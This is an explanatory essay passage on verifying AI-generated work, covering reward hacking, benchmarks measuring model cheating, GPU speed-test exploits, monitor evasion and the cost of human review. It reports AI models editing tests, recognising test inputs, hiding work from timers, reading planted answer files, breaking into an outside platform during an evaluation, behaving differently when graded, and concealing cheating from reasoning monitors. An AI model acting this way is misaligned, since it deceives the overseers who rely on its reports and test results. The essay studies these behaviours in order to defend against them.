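Test sets are often artificial because real faulty runs are scarce. *TrajAD* (2026) creates faulty runs by altering a step in a good run and letting the run continue from there. General-purpose language models had trouble telling these runs from normal ones, while a detector trained on them did better. The detector also identifies the faulty step, which can spare a reviewer from reading the whole log.

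### Looking inside the model

A model's output can look normal even when the model produced it in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to catch such cases by examining the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. A checker records the activations on a trusted set of examples where the model is known to behave well, then flags new inputs whose activations don't fit the pattern. An input can be flagged for an unusual combination of activations even if each one is ordinary on its own.

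*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models trained to answer differently depending on whether the name Alice or Bob appeared in the question. The detectors used several kinds of feature, including raw activations and estimates of how much each activation affected the answer. Some separated normal from unusual cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, so they are too unreliable for a check that anything important depends on.

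*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead estimates whether the model's answer to a new input depends on its parameters in the same way as its answers to the trusted examples. If the dependence differs, the new answer probably came from a different internal process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that progress requires better ways to divide a network into its separate mechanisms. Researchers might not need to understand what each mechanism does, as long as they could tell when an unfamiliar one was active.

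The trusted set also limits these methods. If it contains no questions in French, a good answer in French may look suspicious. If it contains a fault that nobody noticed, the detector will learn to treat that fault as normal.

### Common errors and rare discoveries

A screen that looks for unusual results will miss an error that most results share. Suppose ten AI agents analyse the same survey and nine forget to remove the 999s that stand for missing answers. A screen that compares their results will flag the tenth, which is the only correct one. Shared errors are more likely when all the agents are copies of one model. A model trained to pass a screen may also learn to make its errors look ordinary.

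A discovery can look like an error. A test score of 99% may come from leaked answers or from a much better method. An unfamiliar peak in an X-ray pattern may come from a new material or from a dirty crucible. If a laboratory's software deletes outliers automatically, it will remove discoveries along with errors. The software should keep the original data and send the unusual result to someone who can repeat the measurement, for example with a clean crucible.

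## When the AI is optimised against the check

People usually estimate a check's error rates by testing it on work with unintentional mistakes. Those rates stop applying once an AI system can resubmit until something passes, or once its developer has trained it on the check's verdicts. Both processes search for work that passes, so they find incorrect work that the check accepts as well as correct work. Similarly, a search for the best design can settle on the one whose performance the simulator most overestimates.

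### Retrying until something passes

If a check passes 5% of wrong attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong attempts will pass, as with the worthless method that an agent tested 20 times. In general, if the check passes a share q of wrong attempts, it rejects all k independent wrong attempts with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 5%, this probability reaches 95% after 59 attempts. Keeping it to 5% over 20 attempts would require a check that passes only about 0.26% of wrong attempts.

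Repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of accepted work that is wrong. Suppose an AI system solves 80 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and can never solve the other 20, and the check passes all correct work. With one attempt per task, the check accepts 80 correct results and, on average, one wrong one. With up to twenty attempts per task, it accepts about 13 wrong ones, so about one accepted result in seven is wrong. This can happen even if the AI system never tries to fool the check.

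The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Near-copies of one wrong answer tend to fail together, which makes a false accept less likely. Error messages make a false accept more likely, because the AI system can use each one to adjust its next attempt.

### What training adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score comes from an automated check, a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time and a trick passes every time, the trick earns ten times as much reward on average, and training favours it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models may learn such strategies in training and use them in later evaluations.

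Wrong work can get past a check in three main ways:

| Method | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | An agent submits twenty versions of a program and one happens to pass | Limit the attempts, then use a fresh check |
| Special-casing the tests | The program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers | Keep the tests hidden |
| Changing the evaluation | The agent edits a test, or the clock that times its program | Run the checker where the agent can't alter it |

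An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that a model that has learned to cheat may do so mainly when it expects a grade. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, except on an ethical test when the researchers announced that they would grade it and made the grader easy to see. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves when its work must pass a check.

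### How often models cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the instructions. They made one version by changing a single expected answer and another by adding a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong.

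On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the versions with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a test, counted how many times the test had called them, or returned an object coded to register as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

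The 54% figure is the better evidence of cheating. OpenAI's audits of these benchmarks found that bug reports often leave details to the tests, so a model might reasonably take a single odd expected answer as the intended behaviour. But no intended behaviour could satisfy two tests that contradict each other. Even then, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that a model may change plainly broken tests because it thinks they need repair, and may say openly that it has done so.

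Phan and colleagues therefore made their tasks look possible and planted a way to cheat. In one, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Noticing the file doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read it does. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, the older Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

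A benchmark that the security company Gray Swan (2026) released on 1 December gives lower figures. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figures at the other end of the range. The table compares three of the models that both benchmarks tested:

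| Model | CheatBench, all tasks | CheatBench, software only | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

The two benchmarks' results differ much more for GPT-6 Astra, which cheated 47% of the time in CheatBench but less than 10% in Gray Swan's tests. A cheating rate evidently depends on which opportunities to cheat the testers provide. It also depends on the software around the model: Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, cheated on 42% of CheatBench's agent tasks with its own coding tool and on 97% with a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted.

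Low rates of cheating also add up. An agent that takes 0.8% of its opportunities to cheat has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts, for example by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

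Agents also look for finished answers. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave them internet access while they rebuilt existing programs, and told them not to cheat. AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

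### Speed claims for AI-written GPU code

A model can exploit two parts of a speed test, the correctness check and the timer. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a model has to write a faster version of a program for graphics processors (GPUs). These programs are called kernels, but they are unrelated to proof kernels. The model's program has to match the output of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and its score is how many times faster than PyTorch it runs.

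*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.5's programs appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With a fairer test, the average was 0.88, meaning they took about 14% longer than PyTorch. One program was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the program returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

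Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, which affected 11.6% of the problems. Most of the drop in speed came from using a faster PyTorch baseline rather than from catching exploits. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which most users can switch on with one command. On problems that chain several operations together, switching it on cut GPT-5.5's apparent speed advantage from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone reduced it from 1.37 to 1.17. The benchmark also keeps the fastest passing program out of five attempts, so a single exploit is enough to set the score.

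Earlier claims had similar faults. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts how programs written by Sakana AI's automated GPU engineer achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the affected tasks, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. During the training described in *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model learned to move work to where the timer didn't count it, so programs that ran no faster appeared to run 18 times faster. *Kevin* (2025) found that KernelBench could give the tested program memory that still held the reference program's answer, so the tested program could pass after computing only part of the output.

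The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 programs, or 14.5% of all submissions. The largest group, 6.4% of submissions, used less precise numbers than the task required. Another 3.3% altered the timing functions, 2.5% hid work from the timer, and 1.6% stored answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run.

### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often includes explicit plans to cheat. A second model can read the reasoning and flag these plans. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising such statements during training leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intentions.

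Google reported the same effect in October 2026, after analysing a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.

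If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the run only by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention hacking less often, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

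Google's policy, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors, which means giving up an easy source of training data. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it may have learned to evade detection.

### Defences and what they cost

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence against special-casing. In ImpossibleBench it reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on these tasks, though they could still write programs that recognised the tests.

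Hidden tests are less useful for identifying cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little to an AI judge, which did well in clear cases. A program may fail a hidden test because of an honest bug rather than cheating, but a team that only has to accept or reject it doesn't need to know which.

The checker also needs to run where the AI system can't change it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the clock and the accuracy test in separate processes and times a complete AI service instead of one small program. *CANN Bench* (2026) also keeps the whole measurement under the evaluator's control. These setups take more engineering and machine time than timing a function call.

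Limiting the number of attempts reduces cheating, but models also complete slightly fewer ordinary tasks. Across the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing repeated submissions raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting the model stop and ask for human help worked better for some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, with little loss on ordinary tasks, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

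A fresh check can then make the final decision. In the earlier example, twenty attempts per task left 13 wrong results among 93. If a second check also passes 5% of wrong work, and its errors are independent of the first check's, fewer than one wrong result would remain on average. Somebody has to write the second check and keep it secret. It can also be used only once on each piece of work, because if a failure sends the AI system back for another twenty attempts, those attempts are optimised against the second check too.

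AI monitors that read an agent's log are cheaper, but Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench and only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a model's excuse that it was preserving compatibility with older versions, although the task was to stop using the old settings.

People should read a random sample of the accepted work, because reading only what a monitor has flagged can't reveal what the monitor misses. If reviewers read 60 randomly chosen results and find no cheating, the rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. At 20 minutes per result, the reading takes 20 hours. If the reviewers would recognise only half of the cheating they read, the limit doubles to about 10%.

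### Whether training can defeat a proof checker

Developers train models on Lean proofs because a computer can check any number of them. If a model happened to find a kernel bug during training, like the one behind the false Collatz proof, rewarding it for using the bug would teach it to look for more. Training the model to satisfy an AI monitor as well could produce false proofs that fool people too.

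In 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody would post an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is wrong. The flaw would have to take experts at least 48 hours to find. The bettor who expects this to happen points out that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and that proofs are an obvious place to apply more reinforcement learning.

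The other bettor, a Lean programmer, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would expose a false proof sooner. They can export the proof to an inert file and examine it with many different programs, and an exploit would have to escape detection by all of them. The bad definition in the Collatz case, for instance, would have failed Lean's ordinary checks. One counterargument for the first bettor's side is that AI systems can now write 100 million lines in which to bury an exploit.

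The strongest reply to the worry about training is that a kernel is small enough for people to prove it sound, as the developers of con-leche and con-ron have done. A sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement, so no amount of training can teach an AI to get one past it. Test suites don't offer this protection, because some wrong program will nearly always pass.

The proof of soundness does not cover the sandbox, the hardware or the theorem's statement. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, training will favour statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statements in advance.

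The bet will settle less than it seems to. The first bettor could win without a kernel failing, because the bet also counts proofs of subtly wrong statements. And the second bettor would appear to have won if a false proof were so good that nobody found the flaw.

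## Combining checks and counting what they save

A team that uses AI rarely relies on a single check. It may run tests, have a second model review the work, and have a person read whatever passes. Each step takes time or money and catches only some of the errors, so the team needs a way to compare combinations of checks.

### What a policy costs

The cost of a checking policy has three parts:

total cost = machine cost + human review + (wrong items accepted × loss from each)

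The loss includes the work of finding the fault later, undoing it and repairing any damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model has a fixed budget for checking, whereas in this sum the amount of checking can depend on how much harm an error would do.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI system writes 1,000 changes to a program, and 200 are wrong. The tests pass 50 of the wrong changes (25%) and 760 of the right ones (95%), for a total of 810. Reading a change takes an hour.

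The tests catch three-quarters of the errors, but they save only 190 of 1,000 hours, or 19%, if people still read every change that passes. Even perfect tests would save only 20%, because people would still read the 800 correct changes. The large saving comes from not reviewing changes that pass.

To decide whether to skip it, suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in whatever they read, and running the tests costs as much as five hours of review. The last two columns show the total cost in review hours if each wrong change accepted costs the equivalent of 10 or 100 of those hours.

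| Policy | Review hours | Wrong changes accepted | Total, 10 hours per error | Total, 100 hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Review everything, no tests | 1,000 | 40 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Tests only | 0 | 50 | 505 | 5,005 |
| Tests, then review | 810 | 10 | 915 | 1,815 |

Reviewing the 810 changes catches 40 more errors and takes about 20 hours per error caught. Review is therefore worthwhile when wrongly accepting a change would do more harm than losing about 20 hours of reviewers' time. A fault that charges customers twice probably does much more harm than that, while a misspelt label in an internal tool probably does less.

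The example makes generous assumptions about both checks. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites research from 2008 in which formal inspections found 60–65% of hidden defects and most forms of testing found about 30%. If the reviewer caught only 60% of the errors left by the tests, the break-even point would rise to 27 hours. The example also leaves out the 190 rejected changes. The AI system will probably rewrite them until they pass, and repeated attempts let more wrong work through. Reviewers also look for more than correctness. METR's maintainers judged that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

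### When two checks miss the same errors

The tests miss 25% of the errors and the reviewer misses 20%. These rates can be multiplied only if the reviewer is as good at finding the errors that the tests missed as at finding the others. In that case, 5% of the errors, or 10 of the 200, get past both.

Suppose instead that some errors are hard for both the tests and the reviewer to catch. The reviewer would still miss 40 of the 200 if given all of them, but those 40 are now among the 50 that the tests missed. Reading the 810 changes then catches only 10 errors and leaves 40. If the tests had caught all 40 of the errors that the reviewer would miss, the reviewer would catch all 50 that remained.

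| Errors the reviewer would miss | Wrong changes left after both checks | Review hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| All caught by the tests | 0 | 16 |
| Unrelated to what the tests miss | 10 | 20 |
| All missed by the tests too | 40 | 81 |

Each check has the same miss rate in all three rows, but the number of errors left ranges from 0 to 40. That number depends on what share of the errors that get past the tests also get past the reviewer, and a team can measure this share only on work that has passed the tests.

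Human and AI reviewers seem to miss some of the same bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 old changes to open-source software, each known to contain a bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. If its misses were unrelated to people's, the two rates should be about the same. The gap is consistent with some bugs being hard for everyone, though the later bugs may differ in other ways. The agent would still have been a useful second check, because it caught most of the bugs that people had missed before the merge.

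Reviewers can miss the same bugs because they all lack the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five short functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When recognising a bug required knowing the business rules, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and the range was just as wide for a panel of four models from three developers. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate, but Claude Mythos 5 also found far more bugs once it had the rules they broke. So giving reviewers the rules would probably help more than adding another model.

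The most useful second check examines something the first one leaves out. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code and found faults in it, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. One scientist checked such a claim with Claude Code, another AI tool, which is quick but loses some of the independence that a human judge was supposed to provide.

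### Which check to run first

When work has to pass every check, the order doesn't affect what gets accepted, but it does affect the cost, because later checks run only on what is left. Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share p of the items, while check B costs b and rejects a share q, whichever runs first. The average cost per item is:

- a + (1 − p) × b if A runs first
- b + (1 − q) × a if B runs first

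The team should start with the check that takes the least time per rejection, meaning its running time divided by the fraction of items it rejects. If a one-minute check rejects 10% of items and a 30-minute check rejects 30%, running the short one first takes 28 minutes per item on average, compared with 30.7 the other way round. The difference is much larger when a person does the second check. But false rejections accumulate as checks are added. Five independent checks that each reject 5% of correct work will together reject 23% of it.

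*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Sergey, 2026) applies the same principle to specifications. Proving in Lean that a specification rejects every wrong output is slow, so Sergey's team first generates random wrong outputs and checks whether the specification accepts any of them. With this faster test, they found that about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak.

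Meta uses a longer sequence for changes to its own software. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR, which works roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude changes that a person must review, such as those to code covered by financial-reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model scores the risk that a change will cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes go on. For automated sources the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% for those with a good record.
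3. A language model reads the change. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk.
4. Automated tests and similar checks run before the change goes in. Changes from automated sources also wait for a while, so that a person can still object.

A change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer instead of being thrown away, so a false reject takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't discard correct work. RADAR also skips the language model for changes made by a fixed script, because people have already approved the script, and checking one script takes much less work than checking its thousands of outputs.

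Teams can also use the risk score to choose which changes people should read. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a score did equally well on the 810 changes in the invented example, with the original reviewer who catches 80% of errors. The reviewer would catch 24 errors in the riskiest 81 changes, at about 3.4 hours per error, and 16 more in the other 729, at about 46 hours per error. If each wrong acceptance loses the team 10 hours, it should read the first group and skip the second. The total would be 346 hours, less than under any policy in the first table.

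A risk score should therefore reflect both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes that touched many kinds of file, which is another reason to have people review those changes.

### Estimating the errors that remain

A team that skips most reviews no longer learns how many errors it is accepting, but it can estimate the number by reading a random sample of the accepted work.

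Suppose the team in the example relies on tests alone and then reads 100 of the 810 accepted changes, chosen at random. The reviewer finds five wrong but catches only 80% of errors, so the estimated error rate is 5% ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%, which is about 51 of the 810. The true number is 50, but the estimate might not always be so close. The 95% confidence interval for finding five in 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, which corresponds to roughly 20 to 110 wrong changes after the same correction for missed errors.

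Small samples leave a lot of doubt. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs in their collection and judged 37 valid (92.5%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 80.1% to 97.4%, so as many as a fifth of the whole collection could be invalid. Halving the width of an interval takes a sample about four times as large.

The precision of the estimated error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the batch. A sample of 100 gives nearly as precise an estimate for 81,000 changes as for 810, so sampling is one of the few uses of human time that doesn't have to grow with AI output. A team can also sample payment code more heavily than internal tools, as long as it calculates an error rate for each and weights the rates by the number of changes when combining them.

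Correcting for missed errors requires knowing what share of errors the reviewer catches. Two ways to measure this are to plant known errors and to have two people read the same sample separately. If one person finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, then the second person found half of the first person's errors. If the second person also found half of all the errors, there are 12 in total, two of which neither person found. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same errors, and neither method reveals errors of a kind that nobody thought of.

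*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also proposes sampling, but to find out whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. An independent auditor would pick an experiment or a piece of code and question the team that approved it, with no AI allowed during the meeting. If the team couldn't explain the work, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could.

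A failed audit of this kind doesn't mean the work is wrong, and a team that understands its work well may still have missed a bug. The auditors would choose important contributions, so their failure rate wouldn't be an estimate of the rate for all the work. But the audits would discourage people from approving changes they haven't read. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code had fallen as output rose.

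### What studies have measured

Few studies have measured how much human review time automated checks save, and even fewer have counted the errors that get through. The best evidence on time comes from randomized experiments, and their results conflict. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites one with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI assistant cut review time by 23% per change and 40% per line of code.

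Showing reviewers AI-written fixes for their own comments made reviews at Meta take 5.5% longer, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Reviewers spent time looking at the fixes even when they neither accepted nor rejected them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the author of the change and collapsed them for reviewers. Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

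Reading an AI reviewer's comments takes time and often leads to no change in the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. This may be why the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

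The largest reductions come from companies that let some changes skip human review. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the study and put 331,720 of them into use without the usual human review. The median time in review was 35% lower for its changes than for those reviewed by people. That time includes waiting, so the figure doesn't measure human hours saved. The paper also reports that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%, so presumably human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

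Changes that RADAR accepted were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These ratios are weak evidence about whether the automated review was as good as a human one, because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. A fair test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the errors that each kind of review misses. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

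He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. Over the study, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by moving review to AI:

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
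|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Where a policy counts an hour of careful reading for every change, reviewers may be doing much less.

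Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the share of quick follow-up fixes rose. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects nobody has reversed yet and code that is becoming harder to maintain. None of these field studies gives the number of wrong changes that got through, which is the most important input to the cost formula.

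### A case report: the Move proof

AI can also reduce the effort a strong check takes. Move is a programming language for financial programs that run on a blockchain, and its *borrow checker* rejects programs that might use a reference to data that has since moved or disappeared. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker for Move and a proof in Lean that the programs it accepts are free of such errors. Ilya Sergey, a co-author, produced the roughly 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

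Sergey estimates that the proof would have taken five to six months of full-time work without AI, four to five times as long as it took with AI. The paper puts the usual effort at a person-year, which would make the saving about twice as large. Nobody did the proof by hand for comparison, and the estimate comes from the person who used the AI, but Sergey has written several such proofs by hand. The saving could also be larger than estimated, because Sergey did this proof alongside a professor's other duties.

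Sergey wrote almost no proof steps. He spent his time breaking the proof into small lemmas, reading outlines and stopping attempts that were making no progress. Claude twice tried to prove something false, and a person had to find another approach. Claude did best at repetitive work, such as updating more than 30 files to use a new definition.

Lean's kernel checked the proofs, but Claude had also written most of the definitions, so the team combined several cheaper checks to make sure that the theorem was about the real Move:

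- They ran the formal borrow checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's own tests and confirmed that it accepted and rejected the right ones.
- They ran 31 programs and compared the outcomes with Move's.
- The theorem has 23 preconditions. For each of those 31 programs, Lean confirmed that all of them could hold at once, so the theorem isn't vacuous.

The proof attempts exposed three faults that testing and review had missed. Two were in the formal version of the rules. The third was a design fault that made the borrow checker reject some valid programs, and the Move team fixed it.

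The proof follows a 32-year-old method with many published examples. When Sergey tried a less conventional proof with Claude Opus 4.6, a week of work produced nothing usable. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that failure is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### Which work is cheap to check

The table sorts kinds of work roughly from cheapest to most expensive to check.

| Work | Main automated check | What a person still has to judge |
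|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number, product of two matrices | Direct calculation | Whether the inputs are right |
| Proof of a theorem already stated in a trusted library | Proof kernel | Whether it is the intended theorem |
| Translation or speed-up of working code | Comparison with the old program | Whether the old behaviour was right |
| New software feature | Tests, AI review | The expected results, and whether users want it |
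| Data analysis | Rerun and rebuild | The choice of data and method |
| Physical design | Simulation | Measurements on the real object |
| Research paper, business strategy | Screens for particular errors | Nearly everything |

The order can change when somebody finds an easy way to get specifications. Theorem's translation of a textbook from Rocq to Lean needed no human judgment about what counted as correct, because software derived each specification from the original statement. AI models completed 97% of the statements without help. People solved six very hard ones, and the models then finished the rest.

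Teams already take these differences into account. At Honeycomb, infrastructure engineers use AI more than product engineers do. Fong-Jones attributes much of this gap to validation being easier for infrastructure work, since confirming that a server configuration worked is easier than judging whether a change to the user interface is good.

The differences may also affect how good the work is before anyone checks it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, on which progress has been rapid. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

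These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Leading conferences reject most papers written by people too, so a rejection alone doesn't show how far behind the agents are. But if the gap is real, AI-written work contains the most errors where checking takes the most work. A team that measured the AI's error rate on bug fixes and assumed the same rate for research reports would review too few of the reports.
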